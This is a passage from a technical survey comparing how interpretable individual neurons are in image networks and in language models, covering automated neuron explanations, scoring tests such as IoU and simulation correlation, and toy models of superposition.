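On average, the neurons fired on 64% of the strings that fitted their explanations, but only 50% of the strings they fired on fitted. The F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons. GPT-4's explanations are therefore informative, but they are wrong about as often as they are right. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence. Another,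 supposedly for four-digit years, fired on 1959 but not on 2003.

Huang and colleagues explain how such a neuron can get a high score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest firings and five chosen at random. The error will usually show up only if one of the random excerpts contains "2001". If a share n of all excerpts contains it, the probability of this is

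1 − (1 − n)⁵ ≈ 5n

so if one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the scoring will miss the mistake more than 99% of the time. A test that deliberately includes "2001" will catch it. Among the 300 neurons, the explanation score had almost no relationship with F1 (the correlation was −0.1). This sample contains only neurons with high scores, so it doesn't show that the score is useless in general, but a score of 0.95 does seem to be no better a guarantee than one of 0.8.

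GPT-4 wrote the explanations to fit the neurons' strongest activations, but the test counts any activation above zero as firing. An explanation can therefore do badly on the test and still be right about strong activations, since a neuron can have one meaning at high activations and others at lower ones. But an explanation that holds only for strong activations doesn't meet the standard that Cammarata applied to the curve detector.

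Some of the errors arise because natural language is vague. More than 30% of the explanations contain "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items". This could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both, so we can't say definitively whether the neuron fits the explanation.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do what their explanations suggest. They used tasks that the model performs perfectly, such as completing "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They recorded a neuron's activation on the same prompt with the year 2000, then inserted that activation into the run with 2023. If the rest of the network gets the year from this neuron, the model should now answer 2001.

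Huang and colleagues did not find a task on which changing one neuron altered the answer in this way. This is weak evidence against the explanations, because several neurons may carry the same signal, as the six "an" neurons in Llama do. But they also changed many neurons at once. They ranked a layer's neurons by how confidently GPT-4's explanations linked them to a concept, such as numbers or verbs, and changed increasing shares of them, from the top few percent to the whole layer. On most tasks, the neurons chosen from the explanations had no more effect than an equally large random set, with numbers the one exception.

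Neurons whose activations correlated with the concept in the test prompts had a much larger effect. In the first layer, changing the 20% of neurons with the strongest correlation had 80% of the effect of changing the entire layer. The information was therefore spread over hundreds of MLP neurons, and the written explanations were a poor way to identify them.

### Better descriptions for a newer model

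Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, used an improved version of the method to describe all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. This cost less than five US cents per neuron.

Their most effective change was to generate many candidate descriptions and keep the best. For example, one neuron in the last layer fires most strongly in text on unrelated subjects and in several languages, including a notice to shareholders in capital letters and an Italian sentence about black holes. Four of the five candidate descriptions shown for it, which suggested things like technical terms or official documents, scored between 0.01 and 0.28, and with any of them the neuron would have looked uninterpretable. The fifth listed word fragments like "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86.

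Choi and colleagues' other main change was to train a small model as the simulator, which predicts activations from descriptions. Prompting a large model to do this for every candidate description would have been too slow. They also trained the explainer on descriptions that had scored well.

To judge the results, the researchers compared them with a human expert's descriptions of 100 random neurons. Four people had tried the task, and the researchers chose the one whose descriptions consistently scored highest. This person spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could use the simulator to test and improve a description.

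| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human expert's descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Prompted, as in Bills and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automatic descriptions scored slightly higher than the expert's with either simulator, the reverse of the 2023 result for GPT-4. However, the absolute scores depend heavily on the simulator. About half of the improvement from the old average of 0.151 to 0.61 disappears when a prompted simulator replaces the trained one. Some of that half may be a real gain, since a better simulator makes better use of an accurate description. But Choi and colleagues warn that a trained simulator can also learn links between descriptions and activations that people would not see, and so give high scores to descriptions that mean less to a reader.

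The remaining difference, between 0.38 and 0.151, is also hard to attribute to the neurons, because the two studies used different models, text and mixtures of excerpts. Choi and colleagues scored each description on the 20 strongest excerpts and 5 random ones, while the GPT-2 scores used equal numbers of strongest and random excerpts.

In some layers of Llama, the scores formed two groups, one high and one low. These layers may contain some neurons with a clear theme and others without one, in which case the average describes neither group well. Scores also changed with depth differently than in GPT-2, falling from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rising again, so later neurons are not always harder to describe.

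These descriptions have the same basic limitation as GPT-4's, because they are based on the strongest activations. Choi and colleagues found cases where the behaviour they were studying depended on weaker activations that the descriptions did not cover. They also found neurons with descriptions about the Bible that were active on unrelated text.

### Neurons that fire in more than one way

Llama's neurons have a complication that GPT-2's do not. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs, and is either positive or close to zero. Llama's MLP layers are gated, which means that each neuron computes two weighted sums of the token's vector x, and multiplies them together after passing one of them through a smooth function called SiLU:

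h = SiLU(g) · u,  with g = w_gate · x  and  u = w_in · x

SiLU(z) is z multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z. It is close to z when z is large and positive, and between about −0.28 and 0 when z is negative. If g is 3 and u is 2, the activation h is about 5.7, and if u is −2 it is about −5.7. A gated neuron can therefore have a large positive or a large negative activation, and the vectors it adds to the residual stream in these two cases point in opposite directions.

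Choi and colleagues wrote two descriptions for each neuron, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. Sometimes the two are related. One neuron's most negative activations are on text about the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound and Portland, and many of its most positive ones are on text that mentions the east. Anyone who mixed the two sets together would have had trouble finding the theme.

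Two descriptions may still be too few, because the activation is positive both when g and u are positive and when both are negative, and quite different inputs can produce these two cases. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) presents a tool that shows a neuron's strongest examples separately for each of the four combinations of signs. The paper demonstrates the tool on neuron 9634 in the final layer of OLMo-7B, an open language model. Based on its weights, this neuron should make the word "again" more likely whenever its activation is positive.

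| Gate sum g | Other sum u | Activation | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, can be large | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, can be large | The next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | Negative, usually small | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, usually small | "Again" is often the next word, or a plausible one |

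Only the last case is clearly connected to "again". It often occurs on the word "once", as in "once again", where the model already predicts "again" and the neuron strengthens that prediction. Because SiLU is small for negative inputs, these activations are much weaker than the neuron's largest ones. A list of top-activating examples would leave them out, and so would separate lists for positive and negative activations.

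Gerstner and Schütze chose this one neuron as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how often a clear meaning is hidden in this way. It does show how standard methods can undercount clear meanings in models with gated layers, such as Llama, OLMo and Google's Gemma. The count also depends on whether we count whole neurons or their separate modes. Neuron 9634 as a whole has no single meaning, but one of its four modes has a fairly clear one.

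### Does a sparse circuit consist of readable neurons?

The recent case for studying language models through their neurons rests more on how few neurons a task requires than on descriptions of individual neurons. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed that any one behaviour was spread over too many neurons to trace. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. When they instead used the MLP's hidden activations, which are neurons in the sense used here, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

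They measured this on subject–verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and the size m of that preference is the gap between its scores for the two words. The researchers kept the neurons in a proposed circuit C as they were, and set all the others to their average activations. The faithfulness of the circuit is

faithfulness(C) = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

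where m(M) is the preference of the full model and m(∅) is what remains when every neuron is at its average. If the full model prefers "are" by 4 points, the fully averaged model by 0 and the circuit by 3.6, then the faithfulness is 0.9. They also did the reverse and averaged only the neurons in the circuit, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

To choose the neurons, they multiplied the change in each neuron's activation between two versions of a sentence, such as "The parents" and "The parent", by an estimate of how much that neuron affects the preference. With the standard estimate, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits built from autoencoder features. With a more accurate estimate, the difference disappeared, and about 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests.

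A sparse circuit does not imply interpretable neurons, because the test of the circuit covers only one kind of input. Suppose a neuron fires on plural subjects, recipes and computer code. If the test contains only short sentences about parents and athletes, recipes and code never appear, so the neuron seems to detect only plural subjects. A circuit could therefore be small, faithful and complete even if every neuron in it were polysemantic.

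A second experiment by Arora and colleagues gives some idea of how readable the neurons in a circuit are. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires it to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Their method found 257 neurons that strongly influenced the answer. They picked out 23 whose descriptions, taken from Choi and colleagues, seemed particularly meaningful, and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

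The groups largely behaved as their names suggest. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of a different state. Suppressing each group changed the top answer, except for the group for the general idea of a state. A single neuron in layer 23, whose description is about the word "is" in statements about state capitals, had a strong effect by itself. The researchers scaled its activation up and down on 50 questions of this type, and in most of them they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

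That neuron has a readable role, although Huang and colleagues' results on GPT-2 XL might have suggested that no individual language model neuron does. Its description came from the text that activates it, and the intervention independently confirmed a related effect on the output. Other descriptions in the circuit match the neurons' roles less closely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". Both make some sense once you know the task, but few people would have predicted the neurons' roles from the descriptions alone.

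The 23 neurons are 9% of the circuit, but this doesn't estimate how many neurons have a clear meaning, because Arora and colleagues chose them for their clear descriptions from a set already selected for its influence on one question. Some of the other 234 may have equally clear meanings. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that progress will require better descriptions and a systematic way to group neurons that work together.

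## How much of the gap comes from the way neurons are labelled?

Much of the gap between the best-known figures comes from how the neurons were labelled. The 80% for InceptionV1's early layers is the share of neurons that experienced researchers could describe after looking at pictures and weights. The 0.6% for GPT-2 XL is the share whose activations GPT-4 could predict closely from a short description. On tests like this one from OpenAI, image neurons score much lower than their reputation suggests. They still seem clearer on average than language model neurons, but the difference is closer to twofold than a hundredfold.

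### What each test measures

Researchers have mostly used different tests for neuron descriptions in the two kinds of network. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) lists tests of descriptions of language model components. Ten of the studies it lists correlate simulated activations with real ones, and none uses IoU. A similar list in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) covers both vision and language, and its only examples of IoU are vision studies.

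| Test | What it compares | Activations that count | Pass mark | What chance gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection (images) | The area where a neuron fires and the area people have labelled with a concept | The top 0.5% | IoU of 0.04 | 13% of coordinates in a rotated layer pass |
| Quick human rating (text) | A neuron's strongest firings and a rule that the rater thinks of | About 20 of the strongest snippets | 80% fit the rule | Unknown |
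| Explanation score (text) | Real activations and those a model predicts from a description | The strongest excerpts plus random ones | None, but researchers often cite 0.8 | 0.06 on average for random directions in one layer of GPT-2 XL |
| Test of separate strings (text) | Strings that fit a description and strings on which the neuron fires | Everything above zero | None | F1 of 0 for an unrelated description |

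Network Dissection and the explanation score both have a baseline for random directions. Bills and colleagues found that random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL had an average explanation score of 0.061, compared with 0.147 for neurons. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that training has given a neuron a meaning of its own. The baseline for the test of separate strings shows only that a wrong description does badly.

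An invented example shows how far the tests can disagree. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 of 10,000 positions, the 0.5% that Network Dissection would mark. Dogs are present at 400 positions, and 40 of these are among the 50 where the neuron fires. Then

IoU = 40 / (50 + 400 − 40) = 40/410 ≈ 0.10

share of firings that fit "dog" = 40/50 = 80%

correlation = (0.004 − 0.005 × 0.04) / √(0.005 × 0.995 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 0.27

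In the last line, 0.005 is the share of positions where the neuron fires, 0.04 is the share with a dog, and 0.004 is the share with both. The calculation treats the neuron as either on or off.

This neuron passes Network Dissection with more than twice the required IoU, and it barely passes the quick human rating. But "dog" accounts for only about 8% of the variance in its firing, and it doesn't fire at 360 of the 400 positions with dogs. Depending on the test they used, researchers could fairly report this neuron as either a dog detector or unexplained.

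The correlation also depends on which positions we include. Suppose we sample much as OpenAI did for GPT-2, taking 25 positions where the neuron fires and 25 at random. About 20 of the first group will contain a dog, but only about one of the random positions will, and the neuron will probably fire at none of the random ones. The correlation is then about 0.77, almost three times as high as before, although the neuron and its label are the same.

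Oikarinen and colleagues tested many such measures on neurons from vision and language models. For each neuron, they started with correct labels, then also labelled random inputs as containing the concept until twice as many inputs had that label. A reliable measure should then give a lower score, because the label has become too broad. Scores for IoU and ordinary correlation fell for more than 99% of neurons. Correlation measured on a mix of random inputs and those that activate the neuron most strongly fell for only 60%. The share of firings that fit the concept never fell, because every firing that fit before still did.

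EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, but it covers every case where the unit fires, so it can still do well in a simulation test.

The problem is worst for neurons that rarely fire. In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, when a neuron was active on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except the share of firings that fit the label could distinguish a perfect label from one twice as broad. For neurons that fired less often, several measures could hardly do so. OpenAI's method therefore gave generous scores to GPT-2's neurons, most of which fire rarely. Scoring them on random text alone would lower their scores and widen the gap.

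### The same procedure on images and text

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) applies nearly the same IoU test to image and text data. It extends Network Dissection by letting a label combine several concepts, as in "(water or river) and not blue". The search starts from single concepts, adds one more to each of the ten best labels, keeps the ten best results by IoU and repeats.

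The image neurons were the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network used to recognise scenes. The text neurons came from a model that classifies whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This model is a small recurrent network, which processes a sentence word by word, followed by an MLP. It differs from GPT-2 in design and task, so the experiment is better evidence about the test than about language models.

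The image neurons had an average IoU of 0.059 when each label was a single concept. With up to ten concepts per label, the average rose to 0.099 and then levelled off. One neuron labelled "bullring" had an IoU of 0.05. A longer label, which described it as responding to sports fields other than football fields, raised its IoU to 0.17. In such cases the neuron had a clear meaning, but no single concept on the list described it.

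The four text neurons that Mu and Andreas present as examples have IoUs between 0.118 and 0.586, all above the average for image neurons. This doesn't mean that text neurons are easier to interpret, because Mu and Andreas counted an image neuron as active only in its top 0.5% of positions, but a text neuron as active whenever its output was above zero. They also left out text neurons that were active on fewer than 5% of the sentence pairs.

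The neuron with an IoU of 0.586 is labelled as detecting pairs in which the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every pair of sentences fits this label. If a neuron is active on 59% of inputs, any label that is always true will have an IoU of 0.59, even if it is unrelated to what the neuron detects. Mu and Andreas describe the function of the 0.586 neuron as unclear.

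They also measured how accurate each network was on the inputs that activated a given neuron. This accuracy correlated positively with the neuron's IoU in the image network (0.31) and negatively in the text network (−0.60). The available text labels were mostly individual words and parts of speech, so the neurons that matched them best relied on crude shortcuts. For example, several fired when the second sentence contained a word like "sleeping", which in the training data often meant that the sentences contradicted each other. The list had no good label for a neuron that compared the meanings of the two sentences.

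A low score can therefore mean that a neuron does something that no label on the list describes. This explanation is weaker for GPT-2, because GPT-4 wrote the descriptions of its neurons instead of choosing them from a list. However, each description had to be a short phrase, and GPT-4 based it only on the examples that activated the neuron most strongly.

*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) applied another measure, an automatic interpretability score developed for image neurons, to four image models and three language models, including GPT-2. In both groups, neurons with higher scores were more likely to have a close counterpart in another model, though the relationship was weaker for language. This suggests that the score measures a real property of neurons in language models too.

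Zhou and Klindt's comparison doesn't tell us whether image neurons or language neurons are clearer. They gave the language models one word at a time, and the accuracy used to calculate the score then reached its maximum, so they had to report a different version of the score. Testing single words also removes the context that makes many language neurons hard to describe. For example, you couldn't tell from single words that a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't".

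### Predicting the activations of image neurons

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, gave image neurons a test based on OpenAI's. Their simulator is SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a piece of text matches a picture. After calibrating it against human labels, they used it to estimate the probability P(c|x) that concept c is present in image x. The predicted activation is

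s(x) = Σ_i w_i · P(c_i | x)

where the weights w_i are part of the explanation. Network Dissection gives each neuron one concept, with a weight of 1. Oikarinen and Weng's own "linear explanations" give a neuron several, such as 2.8 × snowmobile + 2.6 × ski + 2.0 × sled. They fitted these to activations across the whole range and kept the lists short. Then they correlated predicted and real activations on images that they had set aside, without favouring those that strongly activated the neuron.

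| Network | Part of the network | Network Dissection labels | Linear explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (objects) | First stage | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 (objects) | Last stage | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| ResNet-18 (scenes) | Last stage | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Averaged over all the neurons in a layer, ResNet-50's last stage scored 0.12 with Network Dissection's labels, slightly below the 0.151 for GPT-2 XL. These labels, which are the basis for the most widely used count of image detectors, are therefore poor predictors of what the neurons do. In a version of OpenAI's ablation test, Network Dissection's labels averaged less than 0.02 and linear explanations 0.07, out of a possible 1. Oikarinen and Weng, who ran this version, note that most of GPT-2's neurons also scored close to zero when OpenAI ran its test on random text.

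However, the 0.12 and the 0.151 come from tests that weren't equally hard. Bills and colleagues included each neuron's strongest excerpts, which tends to raise the correlation, whereas Oikarinen and Weng used the equivalent of random text. On the same kind of test, GPT-2's average would probably be lower than that of the image neurons.

The vision test is also unfair to image neurons in one respect. Oikarinen and Weng averaged each neuron's activation over the whole picture and used SigLIP to estimate whether a concept appeared anywhere in it. Nearly every photograph contains edges and curves, so a neuron that responds to a curve in one place scores low. This probably explains some of the low scores in the first stage, since people find neurons in the early layers of image networks the easiest to describe. A simulator that predicted activations at each position would probably raise these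 scores and widen the gap. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduces a simulator for visual neurons in models that take both images and text as input.

The linear explanations also have weaknesses. Oikarinen and Weng used SigLIP models both to generate and to test them, and the average score for ResNet-50's last stage fell from 0.38 to 0.30 when they switched to a simulator from another family. The explanations for this stage also use 4.7 concepts on average. A neuron whose concepts are all kinds of bird may have one meaning, but some explanations combine unrelated concepts. In those cases, a high score shows only that researchers can list what activates the neuron, not that it has one theme.

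The same paper provides a rough baseline for directions that the architecture doesn't treat specially. Oikarinen and Weng scored coordinates of a vision transformer's residual stream as if they were neurons. In the last block, these coordinates averaged 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the MLP neurons. One block earlier, the averages were 0.26 and 0.31. So a score of about 0.3 can be only slightly better than that of an arbitrary coordinate in the same part of the network.

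### What image neurons do when they fire weakly

Most labels for image neurons describe the images that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and Weng tested how much of a neuron's effect these images account for by removing ResNet-50's neurons one at a time and measuring the change in the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. On average, the 15 images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for 0.26% of its total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

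Labelling a neuron from only its top images matters less if the neuron responds to the same thing at every activation level, as the curve detectors seem to. But neuron 136 in the last stage of ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so someone who saw only the top images would call it a snow detector.

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) checked how common this is. They studied the same layer of ResNet-18 as Mu and Andreas, divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges, and searched for the best label of up to three concepts for each range.

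Mu and Andreas inspected 128 random neurons and judged that 31% responded to unrelated things at their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 random neurons, but counted a neuron as consistent only if its labels for all five activation ranges were related. By this standard, about 85% were polysemantic. They stress that these judgements are subjective and should be taken as rough indications.

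The 85% may overstate the number of separate meanings. La Rosa and colleagues found that a neuron often activates weakly for more general versions of what activates it strongly. Weaker activations also tend to surround the object that causes the strongest response, so a label like "sky" or "building" may describe the area around a tower that the neuron detects. One neuron responded to streets at every activation level, with more specific settings at higher levels. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels, which looks like real polysemanticity.

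In the weakest range, 93% of neurons had labels such as "black or blue or grey". Untrained networks produced the same kind of label in every range, so the search finds these labels when activations are essentially random. Yet labels in the weakest range had the highest average IoU of the five ranges, at 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the strongest, because large areas overlap by chance. If a neuron is active in a random half of a picture and a concept covers another random half, they share a quarter of the picture and together cover three quarters, for an IoU of 0.33. Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04 would therefore be meaningless for weak activations.

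These results reduce the number of image neurons we can confidently call monosemantic. Whether they also narrow the gap depends on how many language model neurons would pass the same test. Elhage and colleagues became less confident in their own human ratings for this reason, so the number for language models would probably fall too.

### Chosen neurons and random neurons

Researchers study curve detectors because they are easy to interpret. Comparing them with all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL therefore compares the best cases from image networks with the average case from a language model. A fairer comparison needs random samples, or complete counts, of neurons from both kinds of network.

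Mu and Andreas examined a random sample of 128 image neurons and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts. Elhage and colleagues also used random samples, and their raters found one clear theme for about 35% of neurons in ordinary language models. In both studies, people judged strong activations, and the figures suggest that image neurons are about twice as likely to have a clear theme.

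The two groups of raters applied slightly different standards. For images, Mu and Andreas started with an automatically generated label of up to ten concepts for each neuron, and accepted any combination that made sense. The language raters had to think of a rule themselves that covered 80% of the strongest firings. This difference would make image neurons look easier to interpret. The image sample also came from one layer of one network, and judges can differ widely, as Elhage and colleagues' raters did.

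Olah estimated that his team understood 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons "quite well". That is 30% of the whole network, slightly below the 35% for language models, so on these figures there is no gap. But the 30% is probably low for this comparison, because understanding a neuron quite well requires more than spotting a theme in its strongest examples.

Correcting for selection shrinks the gap a great deal if we start from the curve detectors. It makes less difference to the 80% estimate for the early layers of InceptionV1, because that estimate covers all 1,056 neurons in those layers. Some selection remains, since the researchers chose which layers to study and image neurons are easiest to describe in early layers.

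### Pictures are easier to inspect than text

A person can compare a dozen pictures almost at once but has to read a dozen text excerpts one by one, so a rater working quickly is more likely to miss a theme in text. This could explain part of the difference between 69% and 35%. It explains much less of the low scores in automatic tests, because a language model can read every excerpt and consider many candidate descriptions, as in Choi and colleagues' work.

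Text also has no simple equivalent of feature visualisation. That method adjusts each pixel of a picture slightly, but tokens are discrete, so "dog" can't be moved slightly towards "cat". An experimenter can adjust the vectors that represent the tokens, but the result usually doesn't correspond to real words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 20-token sentence has about a million possible single-token changes.

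Explanations of language neurons therefore more often lack evidence that a feature causes the neuron to fire, rather than merely occurring when it fires. Bills and colleagues warned that even their high-scoring explanations describe correlations and could fail badly on text unlike the text they used.

Text that tests an existing explanation is easier to write. Atkinson and Feucht describe a method called Summarize and Score, in which a language model writes text to fit a description and the researchers measure how much the text raises the activation. They also describe MAIA, a system for image neurons that generates and edits pictures and uses the results to plan its next experiment. Methods that start from a description can show that it is wrong, but they are less likely to reveal a trigger nobody has suspected.

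Better synthesis for text could raise or lower the language figure. It would clarify some neurons that now look confusing because their top examples share only incidental features. It would also reveal second meanings in neurons that now look clean, as feature visualisation did for the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cats and cars. La Rosa and colleagues note that synthesised pictures are often abstract, capture few of a neuron's patterns and can differ each time they are generated. They cite evidence that real examples help people more.

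Image researchers also have better labels. In the scene dataset that Mu and Andreas used, people have marked the pixels where each of 1,105 concepts appears. In text, words and parts of speech are easy to label automatically, but nobody has marked every token of a large collection for things like sarcasm, legal reasoning or a change of subject. OpenAI relied on GPT-4 as a simulator to judge where a description applied, and GPT-4's mistakes lowered some scores. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may also reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns rather than a good description. More reliable labels would probably raise the scores of language neurons that have a clear meaning, and so narrow the gap.

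Image neurons would also score higher with better labels. Of the 88 neurons that Mu and Andreas found meaningful, 28 responded to a visual pattern that the list of concepts couldn't describe properly. One detected vertical rails, but the best label the search found was "cradle or autobus or fire escape". A list with more shapes and patterns would raise the IoU of such neurons, and also of the edge detectors that Network Dissection misses in early layers.

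### What is left of the gap

The roughly twofold difference between the two random samples is the best available estimate of the remaining gap, but it is weak because it compares two small studies with different raters and rules, and covers only strong activations. The simulation tests are consistent with a remaining gap but can't establish its size, because none of these studies scored image and language neurons with the same simulator, sampling and level of detail in the recorded activations.

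Other evidence for a real difference comes from within each kind of network, so it doesn't require comparing scores between fields. Neurons score better than random directions in both kinds of network, but those in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL still score far below the directions that OpenAI found by searching the same layer. Poor descriptions alone can't explain that shortfall, although the model may not use the directions OpenAI found. In InceptionV1, the weights of the curve detectors match their labels, and this match doesn't depend on the scoring method.

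## Do denser visual features leave neurons less reason to be shared?

Denser features probably discourage sharing, but nobody has measured densities in both kinds of network well enough to say how much of the difference in interpretability this explains. The argument is that rare features interfere less when they share a neuron, so a language model, which has to represent many rare names and word senses, should gain more from sharing than an image network does. In toy networks, lowering feature density is enough to turn a layer of neurons that each respond to one feature into a layer of neurons that respond to several, but the evidence from real networks is much weaker.

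### The price of sharing

Elhage and colleagues studied a case with two features and only one dimension to store them in. Each feature is present with probability p, and then takes a value between 0 and 1. The network can give the dimension to x₁ and ignore x₂, or it can store the two in opposite directions:

h = x₁ − x₂

output for x₁ = ReLU(h), output for x₂ = ReLU(−h)

If only one feature is present, the network recovers it exactly, because the ReLU sets the other feature's negative output to zero. If both are present, they partly cancel, and if their values are equal, the network outputs zero for both.

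When both features matter equally, ignoring x₂ gives an average squared error of p/3, because it causes an error whenever x₂ is present. Sharing causes an error only when both features are present. If the features are independent, this happens p² of the time, and the average squared error is p²/3. Sharing therefore produces a tenth as much error as ignoring x₂ at a density of 0.1, and a thousandth as much at 0.001. If both features are always present, the two errors are equal, and ignoring x₂ becomes the better choice once the network can output x₂'s average value instead of zero.

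The ReLU is essential here. Shi, Li and colleagues note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that a purely linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

With more features, the same trade-off appears in the loss, the error that training reduces. Adding up the cases in which one feature is present at full strength and all the others are absent gives

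Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

where W_i is the direction that stores feature i, I_i is the feature's importance and b_i is a learned constant. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features. The second is the interference, which grows when directions overlap. A negative overlap costs nothing, and a slightly negative constant cancels small positive overlaps. When features are rare enough, most inputs contain one feature or none, so this favourable case dominates the loss.

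Scherlis and colleagues describe the same choice as dividing up a budget. They give each feature a capacity, roughly the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. In the earlier example of three features in two neurons, the feature halfway between the axes has a capacity of about 0.5, and the other two have about 0.67 each. Splitting a dimension between features makes sense when each feature gets diminishing returns from capacity, which happens in the toy model when features are sparse.

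### Turning clean neurons into mixed ones

These examples only store features, while an MLP or convolutional layer also has to compute with them. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a small network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. They chose this task because a ReLU network has a simple way to do it:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

To compute an absolute value, the network uses one neuron for positive inputs and another for negative ones. An earlier toy model only had to copy its inputs, and it tended not to use its hidden ReLU. The absolute-value task requires the ReLU, which favors aligning features with neurons.

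The network had 100 features and 40 neurons. Each feature was zero most of the time at low densities, and otherwise took a random value between −1 and 1. The equations are

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

loss = Σ_i I_i (|x_i| − y′_i)², averaged over inputs, with I_i = 0.8^i

At two neurons per feature, 40 neurons can represent 20 features without sharing. The network must either ignore the other 80 or fit them in by sharing neurons. Importance falls off steeply, so an error on the 20th feature counts only about 1.4% as much as the same error on the first. Elhage and colleagues then varied the density of the features and judged how mixed the neurons were by looking at plots of the weights.

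| Density of each feature | What the 40 neurons look like |
|---|---|
| 1 | All monosemantic |
| 0.3 | Still monosemantic |
| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, representing features of low importance |
| 0.01 | More of them polysemantic |
| 0.003 | The polysemantic ones respond to still more features |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

Every row used the same architecture, task and number of features, so changing density alone can produce the whole range from clean to mixed neurons. At intermediate densities, the same layer contains both kinds, and the most important features tend to have dedicated neurons.

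Many of the mixed neurons had one main feature with a large weight and one or more others with small weights. In one arrangement, a neuron has input weights of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, and the network compensates with output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2 and it correctly contributes 1 to the output for A. When B is −1, the activation is ½, but the neuron correctly contributes 1 to the output for B.

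However, A also adds a false signal of 4 to the output for B. Another neuron cancels this signal by strongly suppressing that output whenever A would interfere. Someone who looked only at the mixed neuron's strongest activations would see A and wrongly conclude that the neuron responds only to A, as can happen with real language model neurons.

The model's features were all equally dense and independent of each other. Real features are neither. The densities at which mixing begins would also shift with a different number of neurons or a flatter importance curve, so we can't use the table to predict how mixed InceptionV1's neurons should be from the density of curve features.

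### How many more features can a layer hold if they are rare?

Elhage and colleagues also derived a limit on storage from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly zero vector from a few measurements. To recover n values of which at most k are non-zero, a layer needs a width m of at least the order of k log(n/k). If each feature has density p, about pn of them are present at once, so k is about pn and the requirement becomes

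m ≥ C · n · p · log(1/p)

for some constant C. The product p log(1/p) is 0.230 at p = 0.1 and 0.0069 at p = 0.001. A layer of fixed width could therefore hold up to about 33 times as many features at the lower density.

C is unknown. It cancels when we compare two densities, but without it we can't calculate whether a Llama layer with 14,336 neurons has room for twenty thousand features or two million. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with width, but by this formula the number of features that a layer can store and recover at a given density grows only in proportion to width.

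Some features in language are far rarer than one in a thousand. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have learned about people, including several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens. At a frequency of one in a million, the formula allows about 17,000 times as many features as at one in ten.

This limit applies to storing features, and computing with them can be harder. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain families of tasks, a network needs more width to compute every task in the family than a layer needs just to store the answers. A trained network may also store far fewer features than the limit allows.

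### Two observations from real networks

Elhage and colleagues offer two informal observations in support of the density argument. The first is that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, which they suggest is because later features are rarer. A floppy ear, for example, appears at fewer positions than an edge.

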